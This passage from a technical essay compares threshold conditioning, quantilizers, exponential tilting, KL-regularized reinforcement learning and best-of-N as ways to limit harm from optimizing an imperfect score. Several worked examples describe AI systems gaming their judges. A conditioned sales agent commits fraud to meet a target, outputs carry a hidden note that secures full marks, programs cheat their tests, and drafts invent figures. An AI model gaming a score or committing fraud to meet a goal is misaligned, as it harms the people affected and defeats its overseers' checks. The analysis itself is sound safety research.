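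Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on return-conditioned models. One of their environments has a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles. In the data, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 come from a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the model already matches how often each action led to a return of 1 in the data. The Decision Transformer's best average return in this environment was −0.02, while always taking the safe action gives 1.

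They also proved that, with unlimited data, a conditioned model reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Most returns don't meet this condition when luck is involved. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, have little or no randomness, which helped hide the problem.

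### What is left of the guarantee

For a single decision, conditioning on success still limits harm. An action's probability given success is at most its base probability divided by q, whether or not luck was involved. In the gamble example, q is 0.02, so conditioning can make an action at most 50 times as likely, and it makes the gamble only ten times as likely. However, the designer loses the high return that was supposed to justify the risk.

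The cap can fail over several decisions. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on its staff's records and conditions on meeting a quarterly target. Half of all quarters are good, and everyone meets the target. In bad quarters nobody can meet it honestly, and the staff commit fraud to meet it in one bad quarter in 1,000. The staff therefore meet the target just over half the time, so under the cap, conditioning should make fraud at most about twice as likely. But in the records, staff who met the target in a bad quarter always did so by fraud. An agent that sees it is in a bad quarter and still conditions on meeting the target will commit fraud every time, 1,000 times as often as the staff do in bad quarters.

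The calculation goes wrong because bad quarters make up only about one in 1,000 of the records of success but are as common as ever in reality. A bad quarter makes the task harder partway through, so a fixed target again selects more strongly. If nothing in the environment were random, the cap of 1/q would hold for the whole episode, however many decisions it contained.

### Taking luck out of the selection

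One repair is to change only the agent's choices and hold the environment's probabilities fixed. Levine does this by looking for the policy that comes closest to the tilted distribution. The soft maximum over events then becomes an ordinary average, and the result is KL-regularized reinforcement learning. In the gamble example, this reduces the chance of gambling from 55% to about one in a billion at the same β.

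Another option is to keep conditioning but change the label. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group carries no information about luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gamble example, the safe episodes would form one group, labelled 1, and all the gambles would form another, labelled −3.6. Conditioning on the higher label then gives the safe action.

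To find such groups, ESPER trains one network to predict what the environment will do next and another to assign groups that don't improve those predictions. ESPER reached the maximum return of 1 in the gambling environment. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, it scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a randomized opponent, while the Decision Transformer scored 0.80. On the same scale, ESPER scored 0.81 at the number puzzle 2048 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

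The robot's advantage labels are a similar partial fix. The advantage is defined as an average over everything that might happen after an action, but the engineers estimate it from a single attempt. During the initial training, they compare the value function's prediction with how the whole attempt turned out, so a clumsy action followed by good luck can get a positive label. Later they use only the outcome of the next 50 steps and the value function's estimate at that point, which removes the effect of any luck after those steps.

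Selecting a top fraction of candidates doesn't solve the problem if they are ranked by individual outcomes. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, studied a search method that samples candidates, keeps the top-scoring percentage and concentrates the next round of samples on them. When scores are noisy, the method favours candidates with a high return at some percentile, even though their average return may be poor.

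In the gamble example, if designers repeatedly keep the top tenth of episodes and retrain on them, the share of gambles rises from 10% to 20%, then 40%, 80% and 100%, because the gamble's 90th percentile is 2 and the safe action's is 1. If they keep the top half instead, the share falls to 4% after one round and then toward zero, because the gamble's median is −5.

*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) had earlier reported the same pattern in a dice game. The player rolls as often as they like and adds up the points, but a 4 wipes out the score. The researchers let three strategies compete: stopping at 10, 16 or 22 points. Stopping at 22 prevailed when they kept the top tenth of players in each generation, and stopping at 10 prevailed when they kept the top half. Stopping at 16 has the highest average score of the three, and it prevailed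 when a player's chance of being copied was proportional to their score.

Proportional selection works because an action's total weight depends only on its average return. It requires nonnegative scores, so in the gamble example one would first add 5 points to every return. This makes the average return 1.4 for the gamble and 6 for the safe action. One round of selection then cuts the share of gambles from 10% to about 2.5%. The 2013 paper describes Proportional CE, a version of the search method that also optimizes the average.

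A simpler remedy is to try each action several times and rank the averages, but this requires restoring the starting state, which is often impractical in settings such as live services and security sandboxes. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) trains language-model agents for such settings. It ranks single attempts within small random batches and trains on the best of each batch. This matched PPO and another common algorithm, GRPO, on a puzzle game and on questions that require searching for information.

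Threshold conditioning still favors risk somewhat, which de Vries and colleagues consider inherent in filtering samples by rank. They show that this bias has a limit under threshold conditioning but not under exponential weighting. In the gamble example, keeping the top tenth of episodes once raises the share of gambles to 20%, whether the prize is 2 or 4. Under exponential tilting at β = 0.25, doubling the prize from 2 to 4 raises the share from 55% to almost 100%.

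## Exponential tilting and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

A short proof shows why the tilted distribution is the best result KL-regularized reinforcement learning can achieve, what the temperature β controls, and why models trained this way tend to lose variety.

### From the penalty to the tilt

Let Z be the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one, and let Q* be the tilted distribution:

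Z = Σ P(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Q*(x) = P(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms in the second line and solving for the score gives

r(x) = β·ln[Q*(x)/P(x)] + β·ln Z

Training looks for the distribution Q that maximizes the average score minus the penalty:

J(Q) = Σ Q(x)·r(x) − β·Σ Q(x)·ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

Now replace r(x) with the expression above. The P(x) terms cancel, which leaves

J(Q) = β·ln Z − β·KL(Q‖Q*)

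The first term is the same for every Q. A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal (*Agentic Monte Carlo*, 2026), so Q* is the unique optimum. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses the same identity to describe this kind of training as minimizing the distance to a fixed target.

For the founder's drafts at β = 2, Z is about 19.5, so no distribution can score above 2 × ln 19.5, or about 5.9, on the KL-regularized objective.

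| Distribution | Average score | Penalty (2 × KL from the base) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Always dazzling | 9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

### What the proof assumes

Z has to be finite. A score with an upper limit guarantees this, but a score without one can make Z infinite, and then the objective has no maximum.

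The model must also be able to represent Q*. Korbak and colleagues note that it may not be able to, in which case training can at best find the closest distribution the model can represent. In the extreme case, where a program must always return the same output, the best choice is the output with the highest r(x) + β·ln P(x). This is the imitation-bonus rule, which provides no guarantee when actions are continuous.

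Finally, the output alone must determine the score. If chance also affects the score, tilting whole episodes and training with a KL penalty give different policies, as in the gamble example.

A language model has a separate base distribution for each prompt, so each prompt has its own Z and its own optimum. The same β moves the model further on prompts where its likely answers differ more in score.

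### The base as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for Q* as Bayes' rule, with the base P as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and Q* as the posterior. For exp(r/β) to be a probability, the score r can never be positive. Any score with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every score changes Z but not Q*.

Subtracting 9 from the founder's scores at β = 2 gives likelihoods of 0.08 for a plain draft, 0.22 for a sharp one and 1 for a dazzling one. If an investor accepts drafts at random with those probabilities, the accepted drafts follow the tilted distribution exactly. Tilting is therefore a form of conditioning in which the probability of acceptance rises gradually with the score, whereas threshold conditioning has a hard cutoff.

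This reading explains what the KL penalty is for. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't depend on whether the model still resembles a distribution over sensible texts. The reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. Korbak and colleagues further support it by citing a method that minimizes a different divergence from its target and gets results comparable to reinforcement learning, though the two aren't equivalent.

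The obvious objection to the Bayesian interpretation is that nobody has observed any evidence. An ordinary likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, but here the designers set the likelihood by choosing the score and β. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that the likelihood here is "really just a non-negative weighting term".

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows how this can mislead an agent that is still learning about its environment. In its example, one action gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and many others give slightly less than 1. The agent doesn't know which reward the second action gives. If it has many rounds ahead, it should try that action once, because it would lose at most 3 points compared with the first action and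 could gain 1 point in every round. But if both possibilities are equally likely, the second action's average reward is 0, so an agent that weights actions by their exponentiated average reward will almost never try it. The resulting "posterior" has little to do with what the agent should believe given its data. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes the same criticism.

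One reply comes from statistics. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) ask how to update beliefs with no likelihood, only a loss that measures how badly each possibility fits the data. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same answer as updating on both at once. This requirement leads them to multiply the prior by exp(−loss) and makes KL divergence the right measure of distance from the prior. Tilting is the same operation, with −r/β as the loss. If the founder tilts by one judge's scores and then by another's, the result is the same as tilting once by the sum of the scores. The order can matter if the founder instead keeps the top half by one judge's scores and then the top half of the remainder by the other's.

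The reply is a good defence of the exponential form, but not of the score. The scale of the loss also still has to be calibrated separately, through β, and Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on such settings. At β = 2, the founder's "posterior" gives the drafts with invented figures a probability of 46%, and calling it a posterior doesn't make those figures any more likely to be true.

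### What β does

Z cancels when one compares two outputs, so their relative odds depend only on the base and the score gap:

Q*(x)/Q*(y) = P(x)/P(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

At β = 0.05, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This value of β is realistic, since Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed value in open-instruct, a library for training language models.

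The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the score. If the founder's judge marked drafts out of 1 instead of 10, β = 0.05 would have the same effect as β = 0.5 has on the ten-point scale.

| β (ten-point scale) | Plain | Sharp | Dazzling | Average score | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 5.4 | 0.01 |
| 2.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 6.3 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
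| 1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 8.5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 2.25 |

The order of the three kinds of draft reverses near β = 2.8. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for such crossing points. Two outputs become equally likely when β equals the gap in their scores divided by the gap in the logarithms of their base probabilities. In one simulation, a common output scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1. The formula put the crossing at β = 0.132, and the more likely output under the trained policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

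Designers can also set a target KL divergence and let β vary. According to Lambert, the first project to train language models on human feedback did this. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below the target, by at most 2% at a time.

Setting β to zero removes the penalty and leaves the average score as the objective. Any probability on a lower-scoring output reduces that average, so the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If there is a single best text, the model writes it every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect score and a perfect search. They list losses of fluency and variety in experiments on translation, summarization, story writing and code.

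Whether this is a fault depends on the task. A founder who needs one plan and has a reliable judge should want the best plan every time, and one who needs ten different plans could have the judge reward variety. Korbak and colleagues accept that people may only want the best output for a translation or a summary, but add that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. There is a stronger case for spreading probability across several drafts when the judge is fallible, because the top-scoring draft may contain invented figures.

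### When the target itself has little variety

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that at common settings of the penalty, which is meant to prevent this collapse, the optimum is already concentrated on one kind of answer. At β = 0.001, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-scoring one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Almost no variety in a model's outputs may therefore be the correct solution to its training problem.

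*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives positive probability to every output the base model can produce, and concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because an output with probability 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

Equal scores can also reduce variety. When two correct answers earn the same score, their relative odds are the same in the optimum as in the base, whatever the value of β. If the base produces one of them a thousand times as often as the other, the optimum does too, and the rarer answer may never appear.

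Other penalties also have problems. Some engineers reverse the KL divergence, averaging over the base instead of the new distribution, to try to cover more answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target to β·P(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant larger than any score, so answers with equal scores keep the same relative odds as in the base. A bonus for randomness flattens the base, but this helps rare bad outputs as much as rare good ones. The 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argues that either direction of the KL penalty tends to concentrate the target on one high-scoring region, regardless of the training algorithm.

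Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the scores. The designer picks a threshold for a good answer, and the most common good answer in each batch becomes the anchor. Every good answer x then gets the score

r(anchor) + β·(ln P(anchor) − ln P(x))

Rarer answers get a larger bonus, which exactly offsets their lower base probability, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their scores. With a threshold of 6, the founder's sharp drafts are the anchor. At β = 0.5, the score of a dazzling draft falls from 9 to about 6.5, and sharp and dazzling drafts each have a 49% probability. Ordinary tilting at the same β would give dazzling drafts a 99% probability.

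GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks:

- **Random numbers:** they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, and either number earned full marks. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.
- **Creative questions:** a smaller chat model reached 1.45 on a reward model that had played no part in its training, and 1.60 with the reversed penalty. The common algorithm GRPO reached 1.32. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so only the second gain looks substantial. Of the three measures of variety, one based on meaning didn't improve on GRPO.
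- **Drug design:** a model that proposes molecules found between 4% and 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget. The variety of their chemical structures stayed about the same.

The first result is the most striking, but it comes from a very simple task. MARA also weakens the base as a safeguard, because it removes the base's distinction between common and rare outputs above the threshold. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a hidden note that secures full marks. If each kind of draft counts as one output, MARA's target distribution at a low β would give that kind a probability of about a third. This suits a search for unusual molecules, but a quantilizer is meant to keep outputs that are rare under the base from becoming common.

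### When training misses the target

The experiment with random numbers also shows the other kind of failure. Both answers earned the same score, so the target kept the base's ratio of ones to twos. A run that gave only ones probably gave them more often than the target would, and any run that gave only twos had reversed the base's preference for ones.

Random sampling can cause drift of this kind. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same reward for every answer, so the reward gives it nothing to learn. By luck, some answers come up more often than they should, and training on them makes them more likely in the next round. The average change in the model's parameters is zero, but under a condition on the shape of the updates, the variety of its answers falls on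 average. This happens even when every answer earns −1, which might be expected to spread the probability out by punishing common answers.

Training can also go wrong without sampling noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base needs at most six tries on average to produce the best response. When training follows the exact gradient of the objective, the average score rises throughout, but the probability of the best response falls to almost nothing before it recovers, and the recovery can take exponentially many steps. This happens because a response gains in proportion to how common it already is, so a common and fairly good response can crowd out a rarer and better one. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy doesn't prevent this, because it pulls back strongly only after the best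 response has become very unlikely.

To avoid the collapse, they use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset the base to the latest version of the model. They prove that this works for a simplified class of models. But resetting also changes the target. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds at temperature β give the original base tilted at β/k. Five rounds at β = 10 would give the founder the results in the table's row for β = 2, and more rounds would shift them further toward the dazzling drafts. So β limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it can move from the original base in total.

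Engineers often stop training early, so the model may never get near the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian interpretation holds only as training converges, and that in practice adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that training with the penalty produced a higher score at the same divergence, but no more true value.

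### Recipes without the penalty

Many recipes for training models on checkable answers leave out the KL penalty, so the formula for Q* doesn't describe them. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. It omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, removes the penalty so that training can optimize the reward more aggressively.

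Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version uses β = 0. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error grew during training when there was no penalty and the only reward came at the end of a task. That paper's penalty measured distance from the model that had generated the latest samples, so it stabilized training without tying the model to its original base. Lambert sees the same shift in recent recipes for agents, which control drift from the sampling model instead of the starting model.

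A model trained without a KL penalty may still stay fairly close to its base. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that when answers are either right or wrong, and under certain technical conditions, training converges to the perfect-scoring policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This is reassuring if the checker is sound. But if the checker accepts some wrong answers, the closest perfect-scoring policy may produce them, and the objective has no β term to limit how far the model moves from its base.

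## The three methods compared at equal strength

A quantilizer limits the largest density ratio, while exponential tilting limits the KL divergence. When both are set to the same KL divergence, tilting has the higher average score but returns extreme outputs far more often. Threshold conditioning is a quantilizer when the output alone determines the score, so it needs no separate comparison in that case.

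### Two constrained problems

Both methods maximize the average score, Σ Q(x)·r(x), under different constraints on the new distribution Q:

- **Quantilizer:** Q(x)/P(x) ≤ 1/q for every output x
- **Tilting:** KL(Q‖P) ≤ K, for some budget K

Taylor's optimality theorem covers the quantilizer. For tilting, choose β so that the tilted distribution Q* has KL equal to the budget. Q* maximizes average score minus β × KL. Any other distribution within the budget has a KL penalty no larger than that of Q*, so if its average score were higher, it would exceed Q* on this objective, which is impossible. Setting a budget is therefore equivalent to setting the temperature β, unless the budget is large enough to return only top-scoring outputs (2.30 nats for the founder), in which case the best choice is to maximize.

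Financial analysts use the same two problems, with losses in place of scores, to find how large the average loss could be if their assumed probabilities are somewhat wrong. Pichler and Schlotter (2018) compare the two in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*. Capping the density ratio gives the Average Value-at-Risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Capping the KL divergence gives the Entropic Value-at-Risk, and the distribution that attains it is an exponential tilt.

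Pichler and Schlotter link KL divergence and the cap on the density ratio through the Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence, and the one of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises. Any distribution whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q therefore has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q), but a distribution with that KL divergence can have a larger density ratio. So tilting with a KL limit of ln(1/q) optimizes over a larger set of distributions than the quantilizer does, and its average score is at least as high. If the quantilizer's cutoff splits no ties, every output it keeps has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q).

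Neither method can return an output that the base never produces. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as a weakness of the entropic measure, which ignores any loss in a state that the reference model rules out. It is a weakness for a risk analyst, who worries about what the model has missed, but it provides much of the protection for a designer who trusts the base.

### The smallest change that meets a demand

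We can also fix a requirement on the scores and look for the distribution that meets it with the smallest KL divergence from the base. Threshold conditioning gives this distribution if every output must score at least t, and tilting gives it if only the average score must reach some level.

The proof for conditioning takes one line. Let q be the base probability of scoring at least t, and let P_t be the base conditioned on doing so. For outputs that pass, P(x) = q·P_t(x), so any Q that returns only passing outputs has

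KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/q) + KL(Q‖P_t)

This is smallest when Q equals P_t. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses this result to choose a target for a language model that must obey a hard rule. Many models obey such a rule, including one that always writes the same permitted sentence, but the conditioned model distorts the original least. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) proves in one theorem that rules for every output lead to plain conditioning and targets for averages lead to exponential weights.

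The smallest change, measured by KL divergence, is not always the safest. Suppose the founder wants an average score of 6.75. Rejecting every draft below 6 achieves this at a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, and a quarter of the remaining drafts are dazzling. Tilting at β ≈ 2.2 reaches the same average at only 0.41 nats, but 26% of the drafts are then plain, and their low scores are offset by a larger share of dazzling ones (42%). The average true value is 3.4 under tilting, compared with 4.75 under the threshold.

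### An example with normal scores

The founder's scores stop at 9, which limits how much any method can raise them. The difference is much larger when scores have no upper limit. Suppose the base's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps everything above 2.33, and its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.605 nats. Tilting shifts the bell curve right by 1/β without changing its shape, and its KL divergence is 1/(2β²). The two divergences are equal when β is 0.33, which gives a shift of 3.03.

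| | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Tilting, β = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Average score | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| Share of outputs scoring below 2.33 | 0 | 24% |
| Chance of a score above 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 |
| Density ratio at a score of 3.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Density ratio at a score of 5 | 100 | about 39,000 |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | no limit |

At the same average log ratio, tilting gives an average score 0.37 points higher than threshold conditioning does and makes a score above 5 about 860 times as likely. This is because tilting raises the probability of moderately good outputs less and the probability of extreme ones more.

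Suppose that every output scoring above 5 has a hidden cost of 1,000 points and no other output has any. The average hidden cost under the base is 0.0003 points, too little to notice. The quantilizer raises it 100-fold, to about 0.03 points, so the average true value is still 2.64. Tilting raises it to about 25 points, and the average true value falls to −22. A hidden cost of just 15 points on these outputs is enough to cancel tilting's lead. Tilting's density ratio to the base also keeps growing with the score, so an adversary could do even more damage by hiding the cost higher up, and no fixed multiple of the base's average cost limits the harm.

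Tilting is safer than the quantilizer if the judge errs only on outputs scoring between 2.33 and 3.03, because about 88% of the quantilizer's outputs fall in that range, compared with 26% under tilting. But the designer has a fair chance of catching such errors beforehand, since about one base output in 114 falls in the range. Only one in 3.5 million scores above 5, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss errors there.

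Matching the methods on average score is a reasonable alternative to matching them on KL divergence, which arguably reflects neither safety nor usefulness, only the quantity that tilting keeps low. Tilting needs a KL divergence of only 3.55 nats to reach an average score of 2.67, but its chance of a score above 5 is still nearly 1%, about 340 times the quantilizer's.

Tilting's advantage also depends on whether the size of the score matters. At 4.605 nats, an output from the quantilizer outscores a random base output 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.4% for a tilted output. If a high score means only that an output is probably better than most, the quantilizer is ahead on this measure too.

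### Pass/fail scores

The gap between the methods nearly disappears when the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Tilting then multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). If the base passes with probability p, the tilted distribution passes with probability

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With a base pass rate of 1%, tilting raises the pass rate to 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.55% at β = 0.1. It doesn't change the relative probabilities among outputs that pass, or among those that fail. Tilting at β = 0.2 is therefore the same as conditioning on a pass 60% of the time and on a fail the other 40%.

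When a pass/fail score is tilted, the density ratio of a passing output is the new pass rate divided by the old pass rate, p. This ratio can't exceed 1/p, so tilting has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = p. The ratio also can't exceed e^(1/β), which matters on hard tasks. If only one output in a million passes, conditioning on a pass makes each passing output a million times as likely. Tilting at β = 0.1 makes each one only about 22,000 times as likely, and the pass rate rises only to about 2%. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold for a designer who worries that the rare passes on an impossible task are mostly cheats.

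With pass/fail scores, lowering β also does less harm than with graded ones. If a tenth of the passing programs cheat the tests, that share stays a tenth at every β. If the founder's judge passed every draft worth 6 or more and failed the rest, lowering β would no longer favour dazzling drafts over sharp ones.

Tilting matches conditioning exactly only in the limit as the penalty β approaches 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the filtered model is not optimal for any positive β, because tilting always leaves failing outputs some probability. With a very small β, the optimum is almost exactly the filtered model. At β = 0, however, the objective is the pass rate alone, so every distribution over correct answers is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer, and the training algorithm determines which one results.

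*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes training directly toward the filtered distribution instead of approaching it through a limit. It uses a family of divergences whose parameter controls the trade-off between accuracy on each attempt and variety across attempts.

### Many independent parts

Threshold conditioning can also produce exponential tilting when the score is an average over many parts. Suppose an output consists of n independent parts, each with its own score, and we keep only outputs whose average score is at least a, where a is above the base's average. With n = 1, this is an ordinary threshold. As n grows, the distribution of any single part approaches the base tilted exponentially so that its mean score is a. Probability theorists call this the *Gibbs conditioning principle*, and *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) states it in this simple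 form.

The smallest-change result explains why. In a large sample of n parts, the chance that the mix looks like Q instead of P is roughly exp(−n·KL(Q‖P)). Many mixes have an average of at least a, and all are unlikely, but the one with the smallest KL divergence from P is far more likely than the rest. So when the average is at least a, the parts almost certainly look like that mix. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) shows that this mix is the exponentially tilted distribution.

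We can check this directly for normal scores. If n standard normal parts have an average of exactly a, each part is normal with mean a and variance 1 − 1/n. The tilted distribution has mean a and variance 1, so the two distributions are already very close with 100 parts.

The principle shows how strong selection on a whole output can change each part only mildly. Suppose 100 such parts must have an average score of at least 0.5. Only one base output in 3.5 million meets this threshold, so the density ratio of a whole output is capped at 3.5 million, and the cost bound is too loose to be of much use. But the average score of each part rises only from 0 to about 0.52, and the chance that a given part scores above 5 rises about twelvefold. If the danger lies in single parts, such as one reckless sentence in a long report, the risk is much smaller than the bound allows. If the danger lies in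 how the parts combine, the mild change in each part doesn't show that the risk is small.

The parts must be independent, which the sentences of a report are not, but their distributions can differ. Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, prove a version for this case by bounding the conditioned distribution between a slightly weaker tilt and a slightly stronger one. Their proof requires log-concave distributions, which are well-behaved and single-peaked, and enough total variance across the parts. In their normal example, the principle fails if the variances add up to a finite number, because the early parts then make up a fixed share of the total however many others follow.

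It can also fail when scores are heavy-tailed. The most likely way to get a high average may then be for one part to have an enormous score while the others stay ordinary. Physicists call this condensation.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N falls between the quantilizer and tilting. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive its exact distribution. Let u(x) be the probability that a random base output scores no higher than x, so that the median output has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. For continuous scores, best-of-N gives an output a density ratio of

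N·u(x)^(N−1)

The ratio is at most N, so the cost bound is k × N. The ratio decreases smoothly as u(x) falls instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. The formula is also an exponential tilt, with ln u(x) as the score and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N is therefore the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning on a score that depends only on rank.

For continuous scores, the KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that for language models this formula is in general only an upper bound, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the N draws almost never repeat. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit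 as N increases. The gap is smaller for the founder's three kinds of draft. With 30 drafts, the formula gives 2.43 nats and the true figure is 2.08.

In the normal example, best-of-N reaches 4.605 nats at N ≈ 271. Its average score is about 2.85, between the quantilizer's 2.67 and tilting's 3.03. Its probability of scoring above 5 is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than three times the quantilizer's and less than 1/300 of tilting's. If safety matters most, it is better to compare best-of-N and the quantilizer at the same cap. At a cap of 100, best-of-100 has an average score of 2.51, which is 0.16 lower than the 1% quantilizer's, and rejection sampling from the quantilizer needs about the same number of draws.

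Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on rank makes best-of-N harder to exploit than standard training. The cap of N supports this for rare errors, since raising a top-ranked output's score from 5 to 5,000 doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. But the cap doesn't help with common errors, such as the invented figures in the founder's dazzling drafts.

### Scoring by rank

A training method can get similar protection by replacing each score with its rank. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use u(x) itself as the score and then apply the usual KL penalty. If the original scores are continuous, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base, whatever the judge's scale. The normalizing constant is then known exactly:

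Z = β·(e^(1/β) − 1)

The density ratio is largest for the top-ranked output, where it equals e^(1/β)/Z = 1/[β·(1 − e^(−1/β))]. For small β, this is almost exactly 1/β (about 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01), and ties can only lower it. The average hidden cost is therefore at most about k/β, so β replaces q in the bound.

Tilting can still make a rare output far more likely if scores are only rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A judge might give one output in a million a score of 1 and all the others a score near 0, and at β = 0.1 tilting would make that output about 22,000 times as likely. Using ranks as scores prevents this because a tenth of the base's outputs always score above 0.9. Tilting makes those outputs more likely too, which limits how much the top output can gain.

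Matrenok and colleagues used ranks because their method trains a model to match the tilted distribution one output at a time, which requires knowing Z. They calculate that with normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Ranks remove this problem, and in their experiments 1 to 20 reference answers per prompt were enough to estimate them. On programming problems, their method raised the share of tests passed by a model with 8 billion parameters from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers.

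The experiments provide little evidence about the cap as a safeguard. The best results on general chat came at β = 0.0003, where the cap is about 3,300. Training at such small values of β also tended to improve the model quickly and then degrade it sharply. The trained models were less prone than DPO's to favour long answers for their own sake, a familiar way to exploit a judge. But models trained by REBEL, which uses raw score differences without ranks, were also less prone to this, so the ranking probably wasn't the cause.

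Reshaping the ranks can also remove the cap on the density ratio. Matrenok and colleagues allow this, and one of their options converts ranks back into normally distributed scores, which makes the ratio unlimited again, as in the normal example.

Resetting the base between rounds weakens the cap, just as it weakens a KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-2, make the result the new base, and repeat. They do this because best-of-N applied to a best-of-N model amounts to best-of-N². If every round imitated best-of-2 perfectly, ten rounds would equal best-of-1,024 on the original base, which raises the cap from 2 to 1,024.

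## What happens when the score is wrong

Suppose the base can be trusted and only the score is faulty. The score is then the true value plus an error. This error is the hidden cost, which may now also be negative. More pressure always raises the average score, but whether it also raises the true value depends mainly on how common very large errors are and whether they occur on bad outputs.

### Why the tail of the error matters

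Suppose the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 10 then most likely comes from a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because two draws near 5 are far more probable than one near 10 and one near 0.

Suppose instead that the error exceeds s with probability s⁻², for every s above 1. An error above 10 occurs one time in 100, while a true value above 5 occurs about three times in 10 million. Nearly every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and its true value is ordinary.

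| Score must be at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
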